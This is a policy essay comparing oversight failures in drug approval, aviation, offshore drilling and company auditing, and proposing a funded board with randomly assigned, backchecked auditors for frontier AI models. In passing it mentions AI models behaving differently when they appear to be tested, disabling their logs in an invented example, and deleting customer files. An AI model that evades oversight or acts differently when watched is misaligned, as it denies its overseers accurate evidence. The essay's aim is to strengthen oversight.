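| **She refuses it** | Correct refusal: nobody can be sure that it would have hurt anyone | Harmful refusal: people go without, and most never know what they missed |

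Drug approval has examples of both errors. In the early 1960s Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), held up approval of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies elsewhere. President Kennedy gave her a medal. Her decision became famous because the harm had become visible in countries that had approved the drug.

People harmed by a slow approval are harder to identify. When the FDA approved the heart drug timolol for heart attack survivors in 1981, it estimated that such treatment could save 7,000 to 10,000 lives a year. Critics concluded that each earlier year of delay had caused about that many deaths. However, the large Norwegian trial of timolol was published only in April 1981, so it is unclear how much of the delay the agency could have avoided.

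Suppose that releasing a dangerous AI model would cost the public $100m and refusing a safe one would cost $20m. The public would want an official to approve any model with less than a one-in-six chance of being dangerous. But if she bears, through blame, the equivalent of 10 per cent of the cost of approving a dangerous model and only 1 per cent of the cost of refusing a safe one, she will refuse any model with more than a 2 per cent chance of being dangerous.

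The bias shrinks or reverses when the people who lose from a refusal can make themselves heard. In 1988 AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to new drugs, and the agency soon sped up its reviews for life-threatening diseases. If complaints made the official in the example feel half the harm a refusal causes, she would approve models with up to a 50 per cent chance of being dangerous. An AI licensing official could be more lenient than a drug reviewer, because frontier developers are rich and have access to ministers, and the harm from an AI model may be hard to trace.

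Fear of blame can also make an agency lenient after it has approved a product, because withdrawing the product means admitting a mistake. David Graham, an FDA safety scientist, complained of this to the Senate in 2004, after the painkiller Vioxx was found to raise the risk of heart attacks. The office that had approved such drugs also decided what to do about later evidence of harm. This is another reason to have accidents investigated by someone other than the people who approved the product.

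### Deadlines and user fees in drug approval

Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the FDA under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. In return, the agency accepts targets for how quickly it reviews applications. An application that needs clinical data now costs more than $4m, and fees pay for roughly two-thirds of the agency's work on human drugs.

Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in 2008 that the FDA approved many drugs in the last two months before a deadline, and that these drugs later had more safety problems than other drugs. FDA staff disputed the data, but Carpenter and other colleagues found the same pattern in a 2012 study that counted market withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts.

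Drugs approved just after the deadline were less troublesome than those approved just before it, so the problems can't be explained simply by difficult applications taking longest to review. Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Danielle Li later found a similar pattern around informal deadlines. Regulators in several countries approved more drugs than usual in December, at the ends of months and before major holidays, and these drugs had more serious side effects. Hurried reviewing is the more likely explanation, because the date doesn't affect how hard a drug is to assess.

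Faster review can still be worth the risk. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the Act had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life by speeding up review, and that drugs later withdrawn had caused the loss of no more than 56,000. They attributed the whole gain in speed to the Act, though other changes may have contributed, and they counted only harms serious enough to force a withdrawal.

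The user fees that drug companies pay the FDA are less corrupting than an auditor's fees, because an applicant pays whether or not the FDA approves its drug and can't go to another agency. One company therefore has little power to punish a strict reviewer. The industry as a whole has more, since Congress renews the fees every five years after the FDA has negotiated its performance targets with drug companies. The FDA can't negotiate very hard, because it would have to dismiss much of its staff if the fees lapsed.

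Carpenter and colleagues found in 2003 that the number of FDA reviewers affected drug approval times more than whether fees or taxes funded their work. An AI authority could therefore charge developers a levy without much danger, provided that the legislature sets it and the developers have no say in the authority's targets. The authority's deadlines should also allow an extension when a test gives an unexpected result. A hurried reviewer will neglect faults if missed deadlines look bad in the agency's annual report and missed faults may never appear there.

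### How Boeing's employees certified the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. Each plane had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the plane in 2017, but Boeing employees did much of the certification work. American regulators have relied on manufacturers' engineers for decades because they can't afford enough of their own. The FAA used to appoint these engineers, and they reported directly to it. Under an arrangement that Boeing joined in 2009, the company chose them and its managers supervised them. About 1,500 Boeing employees belonged to the unit that did this work,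 and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw it.

The FAA also delegated more certification plans to Boeing as the project went on, from 28 of 87 at first to 79 of 91 by November 2016, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

A strict finding could have cost Boeing hundreds of millions of dollars. It had promised Southwest Airlines, which had ordered hundreds of MAX planes, $1m per plane if pilots had to train in a simulator. A House of Representatives committee report published in September 2020 described how this pressure reached the engineers. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 per cent of respondents had perceived "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

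In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. At least four of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency. Boeing later made MCAS more powerful and extended it to low speeds, but some FAA engineers kept working from descriptions of the earlier version. An international panel of regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA had not understood the system well enough to judge it.

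The FAA's own specialists were sometimes stricter, but their managers overruled them. Several specialists wanted better protection for the MAX's rudder cables, which fragments from a broken engine could cut. Boeing objected that a redesign would be impractical, and FAA managers sided with the company. Managers also accepted Boeing's lightning protection for the 787 over specialists' objections. Neither decision caused the two MAX crashes, but they suggest that hiring more specialists does little good if managers can dismiss their findings without having to explain why in public.

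After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the plane could have about 15 more fatal accidents over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came three months after the analysis. Officials had reason to be cautious because they could be blamed for another crash, but that crash might never happen, whereas grounding the plane would have caused immediate losses to companies that were sure to complain.

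In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve each new member of Boeing's unit and assign its own staff to advise them. The law also sets penalties for managers who interfere with the unit's work and limits delegation of new safety-critical features until the FAA has reviewed them.

Boeing still employs and pays the people in the unit. The FAA's acting head told Congress in 2019 that doing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more staff and another $1.8bn. In February 2024, an expert panel required by the 2020 law reported that Boeing had reorganised the unit to reduce interference, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and furlough rankings. An AI authority that let developers' safety engineers certify their own employer's models would have the same problem, and those engineers would lack the settled technical standards that Boeing's engineers could point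 to.

### The Minerals Management Service

The Minerals Management Service, part of the US Interior Department, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year from them and also regulated the safety of their rigs. More drilling meant more revenue, and a strict safety inspection could delay drilling.

The department's inspector general reported in 2008 that nearly a third of the 55 people in a Colorado revenue office had accepted gifts from oil and gas companies. Two of them had done so on at least 135 occasions. A report in May 2010 found that safety inspectors in Lake Charles, Louisiana, had also accepted gifts, such as hunting trips and tickets to a football game. One inspected a company's platforms four times while negotiating a job there, and recorded no violations.

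The second report appeared a month after the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and causing the largest marine oil spill in American history. The Lake Charles office had not overseen the well, and most of the gifts were given before 2007, so the gifts don't explain the disaster. A presidential commission put more weight on the agency's dependence on revenue and its lack of expertise. About 55 inspectors covered some 3,000 facilities in the Gulf.

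The government moved revenue collection to a separate office in October 2010. A year later, it split the remaining functions between a leasing bureau and a safety bureau.

There is little evidence that the split improved safety. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, found in 2016 that the safety bureau still relied on investigation procedures from before the disaster. Accident figures can't show whether the split helped, because the government also hired more inspectors and tightened its drilling rules at about the same time. In *Structured to Fail?* (2017), Christopher Carrigan argues that the conflict between the agency's duties was not the main cause of its failure. Revenue and safety staff already worked in separate parts of the agency, and the demand for more drilling came from Congress and successive presidents.

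Separating the two duties was still sensible, since it removed an obvious conflict and had only modest drawbacks. But Carrigan's argument implies that a new AI safety office, whatever its legal structure, will be weak if the politicians above it mainly want rapid growth.

### Approving auditors instead of models

Under most current American proposals, an authority would approve AI auditors, called independent verification organisations, and the auditors would judge developers. An opinion article, the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, says the government can't run the tests itself "because the tests don't exist yet". Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, prefers licensing auditors to writing detailed technical standards into law, because the standards would go out of date.

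This design also spares officials from deciding whether to block a product worth billions of dollars. But if an auditor is lenient, its official approval makes its reports look more reliable than they are. The table compares the main designs, some of which are modeled on the PCAOB, the regulator of American company auditors.

| Design | Who appoints the authority | Who pays the auditor | Who can remove an auditor | Who checks the authority |
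|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 813 | The governor appoints the head of the Government Operations Agency | The assessed company | The agency | The legislature, through reports |
| Virginia, HB 797 | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| Federal FRONTIER Act (a bill) | The Commerce Secretary appoints an under secretary | The developer | The under secretary | Congress; the GAO reports on the auditors |
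| PCAOB | The SEC appoints the board | The audited company | The board | The SEC |
| EU AI Act | Each member state | The AI provider | The national authority | The European Commission |

In every design that settles who pays the auditor, the audited company pays, and it normally chooses the auditor too. This gives auditors a market incentive to be lenient, so the authority has to detect lenient audits.

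### California and Virginia

California's governor signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. By 1 January 2028, the Government Operations Agency must set criteria for approving auditors and procedures for suspending them, according to the statute's text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The agency must consider conflicts of interest, misrepresentations, poor records and cybersecurity lapses. Auditors may charge "reasonable market rates" but may not accept payment that depends on their findings.

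The scheme is voluntary (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). Developers don't have to hire an approved auditor, so a strict auditor could lose customers who switch to a competitor or skip the audit. Developers do have one reason to take part, which is that an audit against the state's standards is relevant but not conclusive evidence if someone sues over harm from a model.

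Under an early draft of the bill, the Attorney General would have approved certifiers for renewable three-year terms, and a later draft created a dedicated commission funded by fees from the certifiers (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). The three-year terms would have forced regular reviews, whereas under the final law an approval lasts until the agency acts against it. The final law also dropped the fees, so the agency doesn't depend on the auditors for money, but it must compete for a share of the state budget. Auditors must report yearly to the agency and the legislature on their methods, funding and governance, but they don't have to show how often their findings were right.

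Virginia has postponed its decision on whether to license auditors. As introduced, HB 797 would have made the Virginia Information Technologies Agency license them, according to VPAP's *HB797* (2026). Legislators amended the bill to require a study instead, and it passed 84 to 14 in the House and 40 to 0 in the Senate, according to Fathom (2026), a group that promotes this kind of auditing. The Virginia General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) lists $25,000 in state funding for the study, which would pay a specialist earning $200,000 a year for about six weeks.

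The Act, in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), puts the question of whether measurable indicators of risk exist before the question of licensing. This order is sensible because an authority that can't tell a good audit from a bad one would have to license auditors on their credentials. If the commission favours a framework, it must also consider whether the technology agency or another body could run it. Two weeks before the study's report was due on 1 November 2026, a state watchdog found that Virginia had unclear rules on AI and no guidance on assessing its risks, and that the same technology agency was falling short (Mirshahi, 2026, *Virginia IT agency is ‘falling short’ in AI oversight, state watchdog warns*).

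### The federal bills

In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan circulated a draft bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It would have let the director of CAISI, the federal testing centre, license auditors and charge them fees to cover the cost. The director would have had to revoke a licence after certain findings, such as that the auditor had lost its independence, that its methods had become obsolete, or that models it had verified were not safe enough.

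An official can avoid compulsory revocation by never making the finding that triggers it. If only three firms can audit frontier models, she will hesitate to remove one of them, much as prosecutors hesitated to indict KPMG. The draft also gave the director a more useful power, which was to order extra audits to reproduce earlier findings. But the developer would still have obtained the extra audit, so the director would have needed to insist on a different auditor.

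The two sponsors introduced a revised bill in July, the FRONTIER Act, which would give the licensing power to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes two levels of audit. A developer with yearly revenue in the tens of millions would need a compliance audit if it had also spent at least $1bn on AI over three years. Only developers with revenue above $5bn and at least $10bn of AI spending would need a licensed auditor to continuously assess whether their safeguards were adequate.

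An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could then restrict the model. The Secretary would therefore both appoint the under secretary who licenses auditors and decide whether to act on auditors' most serious warnings. Because the Commerce Department also promotes American industry, the bill would recreate part of the conflict inside the Minerals Management Service. A law could reduce this conflict by giving the under secretary a fixed term and requiring the Secretary to publish reasons for rejecting a warning.

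The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would let developers choose and pay their compliance auditors, with the same ban on payment by results as in Illinois. It would also require very large developers to "retain" their licensed auditors, so developers would choose those too.

The GAO would report every year on the auditors' independence from the industry. This is a valuable check because the president can't dismiss the GAO's head. But the summary doesn't require the GAO to repeat any tests, and the GAO could miss a finding that an auditor had softened if it looked only at contracts and funding.

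The bill described in PolicyRisk's *HR9925* would give licensed auditors broad immunity from lawsuits. Immunity might persuade careful non-profits to enter the market, but it would remove much of the penalty for lenient audits. The bill would also stop states from imposing their own audit duties on developers, so states such as Illinois could no longer provide a second check if the federal licensing office became lenient.

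The bill went to committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

### A board modelled on the PCAOB

Brundage and colleagues' "auditor of auditors" would be modeled on the PCAOB, which Congress created in 2002 after Enron's collapse. The PCAOB gets most of its money from a levy on listed companies rather than on the firms that audit them. The SEC appoints the board's members and approves its budget and rules.

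The levy makes the board less dependent on the firms it inspects, but the board remains exposed to politics because a 2010 Supreme Court decision lets the SEC dismiss its members at will. The SEC chose an entirely new board in 2017, removed the chairman in 2021 and got another chair to resign in 2025. New leadership may sometimes be justified, but a board member who expects to leave with the next administration has less reason to begin a slow investigation of a powerful firm.

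The leak of the board's inspection plans to KPMG also shows that a body that inspects auditors can be compromised. A similar body for AI would need an outside inspector with access to its files, as well as a parent agency that approves its budget.

### Certifying bodies under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's rules on notified bodies, the European Union's private certifiers, have applied since August 2025. A notified body must be independent of the provider whose system it assesses, of the provider's competitors, and of anyone else with an economic interest in that system. Its staff may not help design or market such systems, and it may not sell consultancy that would compromise its judgement. It must carry liability insurance unless the state accepts the liability.

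The Act also sets rules for the national authorities that approve these bodies. An authority may not sell assessments or commercial advice, and the official who decides on an application must not be the one who assessed it. If the European Commission doubts a body's competence, it can investigate and ask the country to act. If the country doesn't act, the Commission can suspend or withdraw the approval itself. No American design in the table has such a direct way to correct a lenient licensing authority.

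The older problem remains because a provider that needs a certificate can usually choose its notified body, as PIP chose TÜV Rheinland. A certifier could also set up in a country with an undemanding authority and then work across the EU.

Notified bodies will have a narrow role because providers of most high-risk systems can check their own compliance. Outside certification matters mainly for some biometric systems and for AI in products that already need it, such as medical devices. The EU's "digital omnibus" package delays the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for stand-alone systems, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Commission supervises frontier models directly under separate rules and can appoint independent experts to evaluate them, so the developer does not choose the examiner.

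### Would licensing protect the largest companies?

Many critics expect AI licensing to help the companies it is supposed to restrain. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, applies the economist Bruce Yandle's story of "bootleggers and Baptists" to AI licensing. Baptists supported bans on selling alcohol for moral reasons, and bootleggers profited because the bans removed their lawful competitors. In AI, even sincere safety advocates would supply the moral argument for rules whose fixed costs hurt small developers most.

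There is some reason to worry that established AI companies will influence licensing rules in their own favor. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Senate in 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models. Established companies have lawyers and contacts in government, and competitors that haven't been founded yet can't lobby against them. California's working groups on audit standards must include engineers from competing AI companies, which will bring in expertise but also give those companies a say in how hard the standards are to meet.

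R Street would rely instead on private bodies that compete to set and enforce rules. It expects providers that give false assurances to lose credibility and money, citing insurers and credit rating agencies as examples. The rating agencies are a weak example, because issuers choose and pay them, and investors learned how poor many of the ratings were only when the mortgage market collapsed. Competition improves private rules when customers want accurate judgements and can recognise them, but a developer choosing a certifier may want an inaccurate judgement.

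The objection applies much more strongly to licensing models than to licensing auditors. If every new model needed permission, a company with a model already on sale would gain from each month a challenger had to wait. The FRONTIER Act requires no permission before an ordinary release. Its heaviest duties fall on developers that have spent at least $10bn, and the under secretary could raise that threshold. A continuous assessment costing a hypothetical $20m a year would add about 0.6 per cent to such a developer's average yearly AI spending.

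Licensing could protect established auditors. If applicants need experience of auditing frontier models, and only a few firms have it, new firms may never qualify. Company auditing offers a partial precedent. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found in 2011 that more than 600 small audit firms left the market for listed companies after Congress introduced PCAOB oversight. Those firms were of lower quality than those that stayed, and their clients generally moved to better auditors. Stricter oversight reduced the number of competitors and seems to have improved the average audit.

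That market still had hundreds of audit firms afterwards, but an AI authority can't assume it will have more firms than it needs. It could admit newcomers by testing them on models with planted faults and licensing any firm that finds enough of the faults, regardless of experience. The test would also give the authority evidence for refusing a well-connected firm that did badly.

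## How far the evidence applies to frontier AI, with a worked design

Most of the evidence on honest oversight comes from industries very different from frontier AI. Gujarat's regulator had hundreds of plants to audit and a legal limit for each pollutant, and an engineering college could repeat a reading at the same chimney two weeks later. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers and no agreed limit for behaviors such as deception. The same failures of oversight probably apply to AI, because a developer can drop a strict auditor however few developers there are, but the remedies depend more on the conditions in each industry.

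### Four conditions behind the successful remedies

When there are many audited companies, a regulator can identify a lenient auditor by comparing averages. Suppose, with invented figures, that a strict AI audit team reports a serious fault in 60 per cent of its audits and a lenient one in 40 per cent. A regulator would need about 97 audits from each team to have an 80 per cent chance of telling them apart. If eight teams share five audits a year, that would take about 155 years. The regulator therefore has to compare individual tests, of which one audit can contain hundreds. Tests from the same audit are not fully independent, however, because they share staff and often mistakes.

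A regulator also needs enough auditors to draw from at random and to replace one that cheats. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, says that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. Few organisations outside the developers could assemble such a team. In *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom*, Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024) had already warned that demand for AI auditors far exceeded supply, and that bodies competing to train and certify them might lower their standards to do it faster and more cheaply.

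The third condition is a stable standard. Faveri and colleagues asked whether an AI system should pass at 50, 80 or 81 per cent, and for most frontier risks nobody has settled this. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that an international network of government institutes had completed its first guidance on good evaluation practice. But guidance on how to test does not establish how much risk is acceptable. A badly chosen standard can also do harm. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a poorly designed scheme could miss the most important risks, or protect AI companies more than the public.

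The last condition, that a second party can repeat the measurement, is in one respect easier to meet for AI than it was in Gujarat. A second team can run an exact copy of a model thousands of times, whereas a plant's emissions change between visits. However, auditors increasingly study things that can't be copied, such as how a developer makes decisions or what its staff say in interviews.

### Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels

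Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to make audits comparable. The levels describe how much an auditor has to take on trust. They recommend level 1, the best of current practice, as a baseline for frontier AI, and count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits to reach it. At level 2, which they want the leading developers to reach soon, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and examines the whole organisation. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the developer.

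A high level means that an auditor had good evidence, but a dishonest auditor can still misreport it. Brundage and colleagues therefore add separate safeguards for independence. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and standard contract terms would make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient auditor. Cooling-off periods would apply to moves between auditors and developers in either direction. They are much less definite about payment, the question on which Gujarat offers the strongest evidence. They think alternatives to the auditee-pays model should "be urgently explored", but they don't say how to pay auditors in any of their eight main recommendations.

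Their description of the market at the end of 2025 suggests it was far from having these safeguards. Most evaluators could use a model only as an ordinary customer would. Those with deeper access usually worked under one-off confidential contracts and depended on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding.

### Access that a developer can withdraw

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says developers engage outside assessors at the times and depths "most likely to produce meaningful test signals". The developer chooses the timing and depth, so even an evaluator it doesn't pay depends on it for access to the next model.

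Anthropic's arrangements with METR show how quickly terms can change. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October 2026, says Anthropic could veto its publication and redact anything in it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. That month, *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the team has six researchers with company laptops and office space. Anthropic gave up its veto but can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks they are justified.

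These terms are much better, yet the first major report under a right to disclose redactions included a smaller share of its evidence than the earlier review had. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions. The earlier review had drawn only on a single company document, so there was less to redact. Deeper access gives evaluators better evidence, but the public may see a smaller share of it and have to rely more on the evaluators' judgement.

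A legal right of access would remove the developer's power to withhold its next model. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), draft EU rules would give evaluators access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. Even that right may not secure cooperation. Chiodo argues that a million documents are no more use to an auditor than none, because auditors mainly need to talk to people. A developer could obey the rules and still obstruct an audit by keeping the engineers the auditors need to interview too busy to meet them.

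### AEF-1 and the questions it leaves out

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has written a disclosure standard called AEF-1. It bars the developer from controlling the evaluator financially or organisationally, and requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts of interest. A checklist covers, for example, whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

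Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the checklist misses people who have just left a developer, recently advised one or are considering a job offer from one. The journal PNAS, by comparison, counts interests from the previous four years. In METR's acceleration assessment, one evaluator was in job talks with Anthropic, yet the answer to the question about simultaneous employment was still "No". METR appears to have disclosed the talks voluntarily, since Bak-Coleman's source is METR's own disclosures. The general duty to disclose conflicts arguably covers job talks already, but a specific question about them would be harder to overlook.

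Money from a developer's competitors can push an evaluator to judge that developer more harshly. In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, as an assessor. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. If Anthropic still holds that stake, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose it but does not disqualify Goodfire because of it. Nothing suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire, but a developer could easily use a rival's stake in an assessor as an excuse to dismiss a bad report.

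The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter on evaluators who work inside developers, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), is stricter. It calls for evaluators to have no other significant business with the developer, and for their funding to continue after an unflattering report. On the day the forum published the letter, Anthropic announced that it would pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its models. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Accenture was already the largest corporate user of Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither existed yet.

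### When two competent teams disagree

A backcheck in Gujarat exposed dishonesty because two competent people measuring the same chimney should get similar numbers, but two competent teams measuring AI progress may get different ones. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Depending on how METR analysed the same data, one central estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). If a second team had reported 1.4, that would not have been evidence that METR was careless or dishonest.

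Teams can also agree on the level of risk but disagree on whether a threshold has been crossed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

A regulator should therefore separate questions of fact from questions of judgement. It can automatically penalise a team that falsely reports which tests it ran or what results it got. It should publish both teams' conclusions from the results and penalise neither team for an honest difference in judgement.

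### Three kinds of backcheck for AI

| Backcheck | What it can catch | What it will miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating saved tests on a frozen copy of the model | Invented or miscounted results, and trials left out | A badly chosen test; faults too rare for the number of trials |
| Planting faults with known answers | Careless or unskilled work | Faults unlike the planted ones |
| Comparing reports with later incidents | Tests that measured the wrong thing, including blind spots both teams shared | Harm that nobody reports or traces to the model |

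To repeat a test, the second team needs the same model version, tools and safeguards as the first. Brundage and colleagues note that developers often update their systems without letting evaluators test them again, so a developer would have to preserve a sealed copy of the system on the day the audit starts. The copy could stay on the developer's computers so that outsiders don't have to protect it from theft, and a cryptographic fingerprint would reveal any change.

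Repeated results will still vary by chance. In the earlier invented case, a model disabled its log in 6 of 200 trials. If its true failure rate is 3 per cent, a second set of 200 trials will produce between 2 and 11 failures about 97 per cent of the time. A repeat that finds 10 failures is therefore no evidence against the first team. If the first team had reported no failures, that would be evidence against it, because an honest team would get that result only about once in 440 times. Rare faults are harder to detect. At a failure rate of 0.5 per cent, an honest team running 200 trials will see no failures more than a third of the time, and it needs about 600 trials to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one.

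A model's behavior can also depend on who is testing it. Krywko notes that in August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, reported that frontier models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. The average effect was small, but models were more cautious when the user appeared to be an AI lab employee. Two teams that look like testers could therefore get the same reassuring result and both be wrong. The second team should repeat the test exactly, then run it again while posing as an ordinary customer.

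Planted faults measure skill directly, though not very precisely. A team that finds 16 of 20 scores 80 per cent, but its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56 to 94 per cent. A dishonest team that can recognise the planted faults will report them and continue to understate the real ones.

Incidents are the only one of these checks that doesn't depend on someone designing a good test, but serious incidents are too rare to be much use for judging auditors. If lax audits left each of five developers with a 3 per cent yearly chance of a serious accident, there would be about one every seven years, compared with one every 20 years if careful audits cut that chance to 1 per cent. A regulator would learn faster from small incidents, such as an agent deleting a customer's files, if developers had to report them.

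### A design for five developers and eight audit teams

The following design combines these checks with the rules from earlier industries. All its figures are invented. A public board, funded by a levy on five developers, oversees eight approved audit teams. It works as follows:

- **Assignment.** The board draws a lead team for each developer at random from those without a conflict of interest, for a single three-year term. The other three teams do the checking. The board tells nobody which of them will check which developer until the lead team has filed its report.
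- **Access.** The law gives both teams the access that the developer's own risk staff have, including the right to interview them.
- **Fees.** A lead team gets $5m a year at once to cover its costs. The board holds back another $2m for each year until the three-year term ends, and a team whose work proves seriously faulty can lose some or all of that money.
- **Backchecks.** Checking teams repeat a random 20 per cent of each lead team's tests and look for faults it left out. The board also plants 20 faults a year in the transcripts that each lead team reviews.
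- **Omissions.** If a checking team finds a serious fault that the lead team left out, and another team reproduces it, $1m of the lead team's held-back money goes to the checking team.
- **Publication.** The board publishes both teams' findings by a fixed date. Developers can redact only narrow categories of information, and the board keeps the full text and every draft.
- **Job moves.** An evaluator must report job talks and stop work on that developer. She may not join a developer she has tested for a year, during which the board pays her salary.
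- **Liability.** A team owes at most $7m for an honest mistake, and can insure against it. There is no limit for deliberate concealment.

| Item | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Five lead audits | $35m |
| Checking | $15m |
| Reproducing claimed omissions | $2m |
| Salaries and repeat tests when evaluators leave for developers | $3m |
| The board, including planted faults | $8m |
| **Total** | **$63m** |

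The average developer would pay $12.6m a year. That is a lot for a company with $500m in revenue, the threshold at which the Illinois law starts to apply, so the levy should rise with a developer's spending on AI. The same amount would be modest for the industry leaders. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1bn in their arrangement over five years, or about $200m a year. The lead audits would be much larger than current ones. METR's acceleration assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, or roughly half a person-year, whereas $5m would pay for ten people for a year at $500,000 each.

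The closest published proposal is the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, which would have a federal clearinghouse accredit auditors and assign them to audits. But paying its fee would be optional, so a developer that expected a bad report could decline to join. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a pooled assessment fund, which would also make small evaluators less dependent on the companies they test. The fund would not settle who chooses the evaluator, though, unless it made that choice itself.

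### Softening a finding

Suppose a lead team in its third year finds a serious fault and alters the result to make it look minor. The checking team has a 20 per cent chance of repeating that test, and a repeat would expose the change nine times in ten. It also has a 20 per cent chance of finding the fault in its own search. Together these give a 34 per cent chance of exposure. The lead team could lose up to $6m in held-back fees and its place on the board's list, which is worth about $6m over five years. Its expected loss is therefore at most $4.1m.

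In the earlier $50m example, a tenth of what the developer spent reached the evaluator, so softening was worth up to $5m to her. A team offered that much would still accept it. But in this design, a lead team can't win renewal or other business from the developer, and the developer can't withhold access. If these limits halve the share that reaches the team, it can gain at most $2.5m from softening and does better by reporting honestly.

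Softening a report becomes more profitable than reporting honestly once the softened report is worth more than about $80m to the developer. In the team's first year, when the board is holding back only $2m, the limit is about $55m. Many frontier releases would be worth more than that. The board could raise the limit by repeating every test that concerns weapons or loss of control. If those are a quarter of all tests, repeating them would cost another $5m a year and raise their limit to about $220m. For a release worth $5bn, no rule in this design makes softening unprofitable, so the board would have to reduce the amount at stake, for example by staging the release.

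### Skipping work

Under this design, a team would be foolish to invent results. If it made up just ten of its 500 tests, the board would have about a 90 per cent chance of choosing at least one of them to repeat, and the team would have no logs for it.

A lazy team would do better to run every test badly. It could give the model a few simple prompts where a determined attacker would try hundreds, and save perhaps $1m. Repeating the same weak test would give the same reassuring result, so catching this has to depend on planted faults. Suppose a careful team finds 80 per cent of them and a lazy team 60 per cent, and a team that finds fewer than 13 of the 20 loses that year's $2m. The lazy team would lose the money 58 per cent of the time and the careful team 3 per cent. On average, the lazy team would lose $1.1m more than the careful one, slightly more than it saves.

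The margin is small, and it disappears if the team learns to recognise planted faults, so the board has to keep inventing new ones. This is why its budget is as large as $8m. Under the rule, even a careful team pays about $64,000 a year in penalties through bad luck.

### Exaggerating a fault

A checking team has the most to gain from exaggeration because it earns $1m for each confirmed omission. The board can discourage weak claims by making the team pay the $250,000 cost of each failed attempt to reproduce a fault. A claim with a 10 per cent chance of confirmation would then lose the team $125,000 on average. Claims are worth making when the chance is above 20 per cent, so a team can still report an honest suspicion.

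Taking the $1m from the lead team also prevents a subtler fraud. If the money came from the levy, a lead team could leave out an easy fault, tip off the checking team and share the reward. Because the lead team pays, the two teams would only be sharing its own money.

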